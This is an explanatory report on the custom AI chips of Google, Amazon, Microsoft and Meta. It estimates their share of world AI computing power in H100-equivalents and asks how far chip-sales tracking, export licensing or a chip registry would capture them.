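# Custom AI chips at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and what chip-sales oversight can see of them

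## Custom accelerators and the ways in which chips are counted

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes a very large number of accelerators, so governments and researchers who want to know which companies and countries can do it often begin by counting chips. Much of that counting developed around Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market and sells its accelerators to outside customers. Each sale leaves a trace in invoices, quarterly revenue figures and sometimes export licence applications.

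Nvidia and AMD design merchant accelerators, which are meant for sale to many customers. A custom accelerator is one that a company designs, or pays others to design, chiefly for its own data centres. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale, and each has its own family of custom accelerators. Hyperscalers run both kinds side by side, so where a chip is installed does not determine which kind it is. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), plans to install another 2 million Nvidia processors over two years while it expands its own line, as Goldstuck reported in *AWS re:Invent* in December 2026.

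### The four chip families

Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is more than a decade old and reached its eighth generation in 2026. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, introduced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Vahdat (2026) added two variants in November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* describes the 8tx as the same silicon as the 8t and the 8i Max as two 8i chips in one package. It lists all four as still "coming soon", which left the seventh generation, Ironwood, as the newest TPU in general service. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and rents them to cloud customers such as Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Broadcom was Google's only design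 partner, the firm that turns an architecture into a manufacturable chip, until MediaTek of Taiwan joined for the eighth generation, Tom's Hardware reported. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* assigns the 8t to Broadcom and, less certainly, the 8i to MediaTek. The two outlets disagree on whether the manufacturing process is 3-nanometre or 2-nanometre, but agree that TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry, the company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

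Amazon's current AI chip, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. Amazon uses the Trainium line for both training and inference, much of it on behalf of Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) covers the launch a year later of Trainium3SR, an inference chip, and dates Trainium4 to the second half of 2027. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, Trainium3 processes the user's input, and Trainium3SR then generates the answer piece by piece from on-chip memory. Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, but also works with outside partners. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025) names Marvell for Trainium2 and Alchip for Trainium3. A Taiwanese report of December 2026, 聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜自研AI晶片效能佳 台鏈沾光*, still lists Alchip as the design partner, with TSMC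 as the main foundry and ASE, another Taiwanese company, handling packaging and testing.

Maia is Microsoft's line of inference chips. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) introduced the current chip, made on a 3-nanometre TSMC process, in January 2026. It handles work for Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own models, although Nvidia hardware still handles most Copilot-related work, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip In A Bid To Cut Dependence*. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300 For AI Inference* (2026) reports that the successor, Maia 300, also comes from TSMC and that Microsoft will begin deploying it in 2027. The best public account of the design work dates from May 2025, when TrendForce reported that GUC, a Taiwanese design-services firm, was handling the physical design and production of the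 second-generation Maia while Marvell worked on an enhanced version.

Meta's chip is the MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Meta (2026) said in a March post on its custom silicon that it uses "hundreds of thousands" of them for inference, mostly to choose the posts and advertisements that users see. The MTIA 300, which trains the models behind those choices, was already in production. Mint's *Bid to cut Nvidia dependence?* reports that the MTIA 450 should reach data centres in the first half of 2027 and the MTIA 500 at the end of that year. It names Broadcom as Meta's partner for design and TSMC for manufacture. Meta (2026) said in its April announcement of the Broadcom partnership that Broadcom's role also covers packaging and networking. Meta had also planned a chip for both training and inference, but cancelled it. Its engineering vice-president, Yee Jiun Song, explained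 in an interview carried in Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será "Astrid"* that such a chip might cost 30 per cent more, which becomes unacceptable across gigawatts of capacity.

### From a design to a rack

Google designs the architecture of its Ironwood TPU, deciding which arithmetic units the chip should have, how much memory it needs, and how it should link to neighbouring chips. Broadcom turns the architecture into a physical layout and manages the supply, which includes placing the orders with TSMC. Google therefore buys the chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of the world's AI chips, has estimated the costs at each of these steps.

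TSMC prints the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, on a silicon wafer. Broadcom pays by the wafer, so a larger die or a lower yield (the fraction of dies that work) raises the cost of each working die. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the die and feeds it data. TSMC joins the two using its advanced packaging process, CoWoS. Power-delivery parts, a circuit board, assembly and testing complete the module. Epoch AI estimates that all of this costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 per Ironwood.

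Broadcom then sells the module to Google. Its gross margin is the share of the price left after production cost, so the price equals the cost divided by one minus the margin. At the margin of about 60 per cent that Epoch AI considers likely, a module that costs $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. The estimated price of an Ironwood module is $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. Outsiders know the price only loosely, and one semiconductor research firm put it at only $8,000.

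The $12,000 covers only the module. Google must also pay for host processors, networking, cooling and the rack, and Broadcom counts networking separately from its custom-accelerator revenue even where it supplies both. Google also distinguishes a chip from a "system". ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a system brings together "the compute, networking, and storage around the chip". One very large system, the TPU 8t "superpod", links 9,600 chips. The finished rack usually goes into a Google data centre, where Google uses it for its own work or rents out its capacity to cloud customers.

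The sales on this route therefore all happen upstream. TSMC sells wafers and packaging to Broadcom, and Broadcom sells modules to Google. Broadcom does not disclose the split between customers, so outsiders see what Google pays it only as part of a total. In its fiscal year 2025, Broadcom had about $20 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors, of which custom accelerators for all its customers made up roughly 65 per cent.

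Not all the other hyperscalers follow Google's arrangement. Amazon does more of the work itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and that Marvell and Alchip earn much less from it than Broadcom does from the TPU. Microsoft may deal with the foundry directly. Reuters reported, according to The Free Press Journal, that Microsoft itself was in talks with TSMC over capacity for more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips in 2027. Andrew Wall, the general manager of Azure Maia, replied that the reported figures "don't reflect the scale of our program", but gave no others. The company whose order book includes a custom chip therefore varies by chip family.

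An Nvidia chip leaves TSMC in much the same state as a TPU, with the die and its memory in one package, but then takes a different route. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro, or to hyperscalers that assemble their own. By one 2023 estimate, complete Nvidia-built servers made up only 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The server maker adds processors, memory and a chassis and sells the machine on. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight chips in a server with Nvidia's H100 cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per chip. The customer pays the server maker, which pays Nvidia, which in turn pays its suppliers.

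Nvidia sells the chips it designs to other companies, while Google buys chips of its own design from Broadcom. Nvidia reports its sales revenue to investors every quarter, and its computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also given unit counts: 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwell-generation chips by October 2025, excluding China. Google has no comparable product line to report for the TPUs it keeps, though it has begun to place some in customers' own data centres.

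### Three kinds of oversight

People who speak of "tracking" AI chips may have any of three activities in mind, and each depends on a different event.

Governments license exports and require reports on them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence before a company may send certain advanced chips to certain destinations or recipients, and it attaches reporting duties to some of the transactions it allows. An application identifies the goods, the quantity, the recipient and the intended use. The resulting records cover transfers that fall under the rules, usually those across a border, and are confidential.

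Analysts outside government track chip sales, and they have no power to demand information. They estimate the number of chips sold by dividing a company's accelerator revenue by an estimated average price. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and relies on company disclosures or other analysts' volume estimates for Amazon and the Chinese firm Huawei. Its dataset covers one other designer, the Chinese firm Cambricon, and omits Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. Sales tracking counts chips when they are paid for or delivered. It produces national or worldwide totals for each type of chip, with wide error bars and mostly without the addresses where the chips are located.

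A chip registry would be a record, kept by or for a regulator, of individual chips or of each owner's holdings, showing who owns the chips and where they are. It would be more like a vehicle register than a customs file, because entries would have to be updated when chips move or change hands. In principle, registration need not depend on a sale. A law could require an entry when a foundry ships a chip, when a buyer takes delivery, or when an operator switches it on. That choice determines whether the registry covers chips that never reach an outside buyer.

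### Invisible to whom, and about what

A claim that custom chips are "invisible" is incomplete until it names an observer and a fact.

At least three observers matter: the public, the US government and foreign verifiers. The public, including analysts and journalists, has company statements, financial reports and satellite images. The US government also has licence files and legal powers to question American companies, and it need not publish what it learns. A foreign verifier is an inspector acting for another state or an international body, for instance under an agreement to limit large training runs. The verifier cannot compel an American company to answer and has reason to distrust answers it cannot check.

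How many chips exist, where they are, who owns them and who uses them are separate questions. When a cloud company rents out its machines, for example, the owner and the user are different. Public numbers can also be of limited help. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December 2026 that the company installs an AI chip every 14 seconds. Goldstuck calculates that this is more than 2 million a year, but the figure does not show how many are Trainium and how many are Nvidia's.

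Amazon's Trainium2 is a good example of a chip that is visible in one sense but hidden in another. The table shows what the public knew about it in early 2026.

| Fact | Public knowledge | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Just over 1.4 million "landed" | Amazon's statement with its results of 5 February 2026 |
| Place | About 1 million at two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi | Epoch AI's estimate from satellite data and Amazon's statements |
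| Owner | Amazon | Amazon's statements |
| User | Anthropic, for perhaps 60 to 90 per cent | Epoch AI's "rough guess" |

The number looks like the most reliable entry, and it is public only because Amazon chose to disclose it. A month before the disclosure, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or already running. Amazon gave no number for Trainium3, saying only that the chip was serving production workloads and in strong demand, and Epoch AI left the chip out of its model.

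The evidence for where the chips are is weaker. That estimate gives no location for nearly 400,000 chips, the remainder after subtracting the two campuses from the total, and Amazon has confirmed Trainium2 only at the Indiana site. A US agency could ask Amazon where the rest are. A foreign verifier without a right of access would have the same table as everyone else and would have to take Amazon's word for the number in its first row.

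Other chips show the opposite pattern, with a known user and an unknown count. Anthropic has agreed to take several gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, most of it in the United States, in a deal with Google and Broadcom. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* could not establish which generation of TPU the deal covers, and without that nobody can convert the gigawatts into a number of chips.

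### The argument

The case that oversight built around chip sales misses the hyperscalers' own chips has four premises.

1. Custom accelerators provide a large share of the world's AI computing power.
2. Oversight records a chip when someone sells it or exports it.
3. Chips that a hyperscaler orders for itself and installs in its own data centres escape these events.
4. Nothing else records them.

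If all four claims hold, a large share of the world's AI computing power is invisible to oversight. The claim about share determines the size of this gap, and the other three establish that it exists. The gap would matter little if custom chips turned out to be a small share. If some other record of the chips exists, sales-based systems would still miss them, but an observer with access to that record would not.

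Several terms in the premises need definitions before anyone can test them. "Share" has to mean share of computing power, because chips differ in performance. By rated performance, it takes about one and a half Trainium2 chips to match one Nvidia H100, so counting chips would overstate Amazon's share. "Sells" has to mean sells to an outside customer, since Broadcom sells TPUs to Google every quarter. "Exports" also needs a definition, because a chip made at a Taiwanese foundry crosses at least one border on its way to Indiana, and a hyperscaler may also send its own chips to its data centers abroad. "Nothing else" covers many things, including the foundry's production records, the operator's inventory, electricity connections and satellite images.

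The conclusion is also ambiguous because "invisible" doesn't specify who can't see the chips or what they can't see about them. For example, the argument might succeed in showing that the public can't see how many Maia chips there are, but fail to show that the US government can't see who owns TPUs.

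## How much computing power custom chips add

At the end of 2025, custom accelerators supplied about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and Google's TPUs supplied about four-fifths of that. The first premise therefore holds, though mostly because of Google. Almost all the evidence comes from Epoch AI's estimates, which depend on the unit it uses to add up very different chips.

### The H100-equivalent

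That unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that was in widest use in 2023 and 2024. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit rate ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit rate)

The rate is the number of operations a chip can perform each second on numbers 8 bits (binary digits) long. It is a "dense" rate, so it excludes the higher figures that makers advertise for data with many zeros, which a chip can skip. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because leading developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. The US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies the rate by the bit length. The choice of bit length usually makes little difference to that measure, since a chip's peak rate tends to double when the bit length halves.

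Google's Ironwood chip peaks at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). That is about 2.3 times the H100's rate of roughly 2,000 trillion, so a million Ironwoods equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon has disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which equal about 930,000 H100e at 1.5 chips per H100e.

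CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun production shipments of a newer TPU, the 8i, and that its chief executive, Hock Tan, claims the chip's performance is at least comparable to that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Converting that claim into H100e would require a processing rate and a number format.

Chip counts need to be converted to H100e even within one chip family, because performance varies so much between models. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 20,700 TPU v4i chips, an early type, in the last quarter of 2022, with a combined computing power of 1,440 H100e, or about 0.07 H100e each. One Ironwood has the rated performance of 33 TPU v4i chips.

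### World totals and shares

Epoch AI published its first world total on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, and its later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives about 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025. Part of the increase comes from later data, because Nvidia's reported revenue ran only to October 2025 when the first total came out. Epoch AI also revised its estimates. Its *Changelog* (2026) records a 36 per cent rise in estimated TPU computing power in late January and the March cut to Trainium2.

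Nvidia's share of computing power looks slightly larger in the newer edition. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian trade report on the early estimates, gives it as more than 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, gives over 66 per cent for the fourth quarter of 2025. By then the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, about half of them Nvidia's. Their combined computing power was also about 20 million H100e, so the average chip was equivalent to about one H100. Nvidia's average chip had about twice the computing power of the other designers' average chip.

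Google's TPUs provide computing power equivalent to almost 4 million H100s (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), or a fifth of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon's Trainium2 adds just under 5 per cent, bringing the combined share to a quarter. That share could be anywhere from 20 to 27 per cent, counting only the uncertainty in the TPU estimate. The Trainium estimate is also uncertain, and Epoch AI is less confident in it than in its estimates for any other designer.

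Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were split in much the same way. The amounts below come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Designer | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

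Google and Amazon together account for 26.5 per cent. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026, a similar share though measured in a different unit.

Google's volumes have since grown fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100e. That is double the computing power of the quarter before, and half that of all the TPUs in the end-2025 total. The rest of the market is growing too, so this increase does not show that custom chips are overtaking Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that trend held, the 4.5 million H100e in the table became about 9 million by the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share was 22 per cent, almost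 unchanged. The same calculation for the second quarter gives only 14 per cent. Google's share in a single quarter reflects its progress in switching from one TPU generation to the next more than any lasting shift.

For export control, a quarter can be judged against the computing power smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Google's TPUs alone come to about six times that median and roughly twice China's total. An oversight system that missed TPUs would therefore miss far more computing power than smugglers are estimated to have moved, although much of the enforcement debate is about smuggling.

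### What an Nvidia count shows of each owner

Google held AI computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. Counting only Nvidia chips would capture about a fifth of Google's total.

Figures for the other three can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, and 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google. The table applies those percentages to Nvidia's whole stock of about 13 million H100e. This is crude, since it ignores large customers' discounts and the somewhat smaller shares some of them had in earlier years. For Google it gives 1.2 million, reasonably close to the 1 million left after subtracting the TPUs from the company's total.

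| Owner | Nvidia chips (H100e) | Own chips (H100e) | Part that an Nvidia count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.8 million | No estimate | Unknown |
| Meta | 1.7 million | No estimate | Unknown |
| Google | 1.2 million | Almost 4 million | More than three-quarters |
| Amazon | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | Over two-fifths |

Counting only Nvidia chips therefore ranks the companies in the wrong order. It puts Microsoft first, with more than twice Google's computing power, and Google level with Amazon at the bottom. Google would look like an ordinary large customer, since by August 2024 it had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, but it is the largest owner of computing power. Amazon's own chips lift it past Meta in this table, but that ranking is less certain because the table leaves out AMD's accelerators, most of which Meta and Microsoft bought.

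The count would also make ownership look less concentrated than it is. The four companies and Oracle bought just over 55 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre products by value in 2025. Epoch AI finds that, with TPUs and Trainium included, the same five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Google does not use all its chips to develop frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.6 million H100e for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in December 2025, less than a third of what its parent owned. The rest served cloud customers and Google's other products. Custom chips may still provide a larger share of computing power at the frontier than worldwide. DeepMind and Anthropic, which rents mainly from Google and Amazon, accounted for about 45 per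 cent of the computing power used by the five leading developers. Google and Amazon also run Nvidia chips, so 45 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the custom share than an estimate of it.

### Where the unit is weak

The H100e measures arithmetic capacity, which is not always what limits a chip's performance. When a model writes an answer, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters and the stored context from memory, and its arithmetic units may sit idle in the meantime. Epoch AI considers the H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

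In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative for inference, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. The Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes a test case in which each request has 262,000 tokens (fragments of text) already in memory and the model processes about 1,000 new ones. Memory size, memory speed and the links between chips all affect the result. On this index one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight H200s (the H100's successor, with more memory), although the GB300's lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

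Each chip's share of the world's computing power depends a good deal on the measure used. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, had 50 per cent of peak computing power but about 73 per cent of agentic inference capacity. Ironwood had about 14 per cent of agentic inference capacity, and the other 13 per cent was split among all other chips, including Trainium, older TPUs, Nvidia's older chips and AMD's. The custom share must therefore lie between 14 and 27 per cent, and is probably nearer the bottom, because Nvidia sold millions of those older chips. The index used to estimate agentic inference capacity ignores how mature a chip's software is, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput.

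H100e also doesn't reflect whether a chip can run faster with 4-bit numbers, which developers now use for some models. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly doubles the throughput of a chip that has the circuits for it, but two chips with the same 8-bit rate get the same H100e even if only one has those circuits.

Adding chips together also hides how they are connected. The 9,600 chips of a TPU 8t superpod would have the same H100e total if they were spread across a hundred separate buildings, where training a single large model on them would be much harder. The total can also overstate the usefulness of a chip with a high peak rate to a developer whose programs run badly on it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists memory and software among the factors that H100e leaves out, but uses the measure for lack of a better one.

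Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, but a data centre may take months to switch them on. It estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that chips start operating one quarter after their sale. This delay hardly changes the custom share. Without the last quarter's shipments, TPUs fall from almost 4 million to about 3 million H100e and the world total falls to about 15.5 million, so Google's chips still make up roughly a fifth. The share would change only if TPUs took much more or much less time to install than Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, but this probably matters little because recent sales are so much larger than old ones.

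### The missing Maia and MTIA chips

Epoch AI omits Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA because, it says, the two companies produce "far fewer chips" than Google and Amazon. Microsoft and Meta disclosed little in 2026, but enough to test whether the omission is justified.

Meta gives only a rough figure for its MTIA chips, "hundreds of thousands", and the fleet mixes several generations. If there are between 200,000 and 900,000 chips and each matches a Trainium2, together they equal 130,000 to 600,000 H100e, or 0.7 to 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. This may well overstate the performance of the older chips, which Meta built to rank posts and advertisements.

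Microsoft has not published a count of its custom chips. The only figure in circulation, which Microsoft disputes, is more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips for 2027. If each chip provides 2.5 H100e, the average for the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 300,000 chips would add 750,000 H100e. That would be about 1 per cent of the computing power added worldwide in 2027, which will be about 80 million H100e if annual additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year. Even at 10 H100e per chip, Maia's share would be below 4 per cent.

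The omission therefore still matters little for world totals, but it could make statements about Meta or Microsoft alone misleading. At the upper end of the range, MTIA would equal about a third of Meta's Nvidia computing power. Epoch AI's totals for both companies are best read as minimums, and the gap between those totals and the companies' actual computing power could widen as Maia 300 and Meta's next two chips reach data centres in 2027. Custom chips are also spreading beyond the hyperscalers. CRN reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, and Epoch AI does not cover OpenAI as a chip designer.

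## How analysts estimate chips that are not reported as sold

The finding that custom accelerators supply about a quarter of the world's AI computing power depends mostly on the number of TPUs, which Google does not publish. Epoch AI estimates this number by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom for TPUs in a given period by the estimated price of one chip. Analysts count Nvidia's chips the same way but with better data, and Nvidia has disclosed enough to check the result.

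### Nvidia as the easy case

Nvidia's quarterly accounts separate computing products from networking equipment. Between February 2022 and October 2025, computing products brought in about $264 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It then splits each quarter's revenue among chip generations, relying mostly on what Nvidia's managers say when they present the results. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of an early Blackwell chip at $33,000 to $42,000, which implies that Nvidia shipped 260,000 to 330,000 of them that quarter.

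Price is the weakest of these inputs, because Nvidia has no public price list and its largest customers pay less than others. Reports of the H100's price in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Some of Nvidia's revenue also comes from complete servers, which contain processors and other parts, so dividing total revenue by the price of a bare chip would overestimate the number of chips. Epoch AI allows for this by using a wide price range, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 and the similar H200 in 2024.

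Jensen Huang's count of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method. Epoch AI's model produced estimates of 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15 per cent too low. The combined estimate of 6.84 million was only 2 per cent below Huang's 7 million, partly by luck, since the errors ran in opposite directions. They would cancel less well in H100e, because a Blackwell chip is much more powerful than a Hopper.

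Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its accelerators), but he counted each of the two dies in a package as a separate GPU. Anyone who read his figure as a number of packages would have estimated Nvidia's Blackwell sales at twice their actual level.

The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it seems, because Epoch AI knew Nvidia's figure when it set its price assumptions. In January 2026, according to its changelog, Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made its count of H100s and H200s too low. The corrected count was above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. The 15 per cent gap for Blackwell, which Epoch AI decided not to resolve, is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be when the data are good.

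### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

For TPUs there is no revenue line of this kind in Google's accounts, so Epoch AI begins with the supplier. Its calculation is:

TPUs bought = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom share × Google's share ÷ average price

Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. It reported $5.2 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2025 and forecast $6.2 billion for the fourth, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom delivers a strong Q3, cites custom AI chips, networking, VMware* (2025). AI chip revenue for the full fiscal year, which ended on 2 November, was almost exactly $20 billion. This is the firmest number in the calculation, but it includes sales of the networking chips that connect accelerators.

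Broadcom's managers gave the custom share of 65 per cent on calls with investors, but only for the third quarter. Epoch AI applies it to the full year because the share in 2024 was similar, which puts revenue from custom accelerators at about $13 billion.

Google's share is harder to find, but Epoch AI could estimate it for 2024 by subtraction. Broadcom earned $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators that year, nearly all of it from Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

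Epoch AI had to estimate Google's 2025 spending on TPUs indirectly. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75 per cent, and if its TPU spending rose at the same rate, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts estimated that Google accounted for about 90 per cent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, which gives roughly $12 billion, and their models of the spending range from $11 billion to $13 billion. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the capital-expenditure figure extends the 2024 estimate and the other analysts presumably start from the same Broadcom statements as Epoch AI.

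Analysts can also misidentify a customer. In September 2025 Broadcom announced an unnamed fourth customer for custom chips. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom’s Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) attributed the customer's order, worth around $10 billion, to OpenAI. It described the first three customers only as "believed to be" Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware reports that Charlie Kawwas, the head of Broadcom's semiconductor business, later joked that OpenAI had yet to send him that order. Anthropic now seems the more likely buyer. By February 2026 it had placed two orders for TPUs totaling $21 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare*.

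The mistake would greatly affect a chip count. OpenAI's custom chip is not a TPU, so reassigning the order from OpenAI to Anthropic moves $10 billion of revenue from one chip family to another. That is nearly as much as Google's entire estimated TPU bill for 2025.

### The price of a TPU

Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU since 2022 from Broadcom's production cost and margin, which gives $12,000 for Ironwood (v7). The table shows the results. In the chip names, "e" marks a cheaper chip and "p" marks a training chip with more memory.

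| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

The margin adds more uncertainty than the production cost does. Broadcom's Hock Tan said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, then about 75 per cent. During 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said that custom chips earned less than that. The bank UBS estimated 55 per cent. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin had fallen to between 45 and 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimated 50 to 65 per cent for recent years, with 60 the most likely value.

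An Ironwood that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 if Broadcom's margin is 50 per cent and for about $14,300 if it is 65 per cent. With $12 billion, Google could buy 1.2 million of them at the lower price but only about 840,000 at the higher one.

Other price estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. One semiconductor research firm came within a few hundred dollars of its medians for the v5e, v5p and v6e, but the firm's estimate for Ironwood was much lower, at $8,000. Two other estimates put Ironwood at $12,000 and $13,000, and Mint reported that UBS expected the average TPU sold in 2026 to cost between $10,500 and $15,000. The evidence therefore favours a price near Epoch AI's median, although at $8,000 the same $12 billion would buy 50% more chips.

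### The undisclosed production mix

Google bought at least three kinds of TPU in 2025, and neither Google nor Broadcom has disclosed how many of each. One way to test how much the mix matters is to assume that all $12 billion went on a single type. According to Google's published specifications, the v5p peaks at 918 trillion 8-bit operations per second (0.46 H100e) and the v6e at 1,836 trillion (0.93 H100e). Ironwood, as before, is worth 2.3 H100e.

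| All $12 billion spent on | Median price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 | 2.3 million |

The estimated number of chips and their total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), each vary by a factor of about three, depending on which chips Google bought. The choice between v6e and Ironwood greatly changes the number of chips but hardly changes the computing power, because Ironwood costs about three times as much and is about two and a half times as fast. The range in computing power comes mainly from the v5p, which provides only about a third as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the v6e.

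Assuming that Google bought a mixture of chips narrows the range of estimates but leaves some uncertainty. If Google spent $3 billion on the v5p, $6 billion on the v6e and $3 billion on Ironwood, it received 2.2 million chips with a computing power of about 2.2 million H100e. If it instead spent $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion, the number of chips falls by only 3 per cent, but the computing power falls by 19 per cent, to under 1.8 million H100e. Computing power matters most, and analysts can differ on it by about a fifth even if they agree on the total bill and the prices and nearly agree on the number of chips.

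In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 per cent, but raised its estimate of the number of chips by only 5 per cent and of their total cost by 3 per cent, according to its changelog. On the advice of experts, it now assumed that Google had switched sooner to newer generations such as the v6e. It also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin.

The evidence about the mix of chips is thin, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with people who know the TPU business. It learned from them that production switches quickly from one TPU generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters, though a cheap TPU and a training TPU may be in production at the same time. Google's announcements help date each generation, because volume production tends to start before or around the time Google offers customers a preview. Google offered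 a preview of Ironwood in November 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it entered production in the second half of that year.

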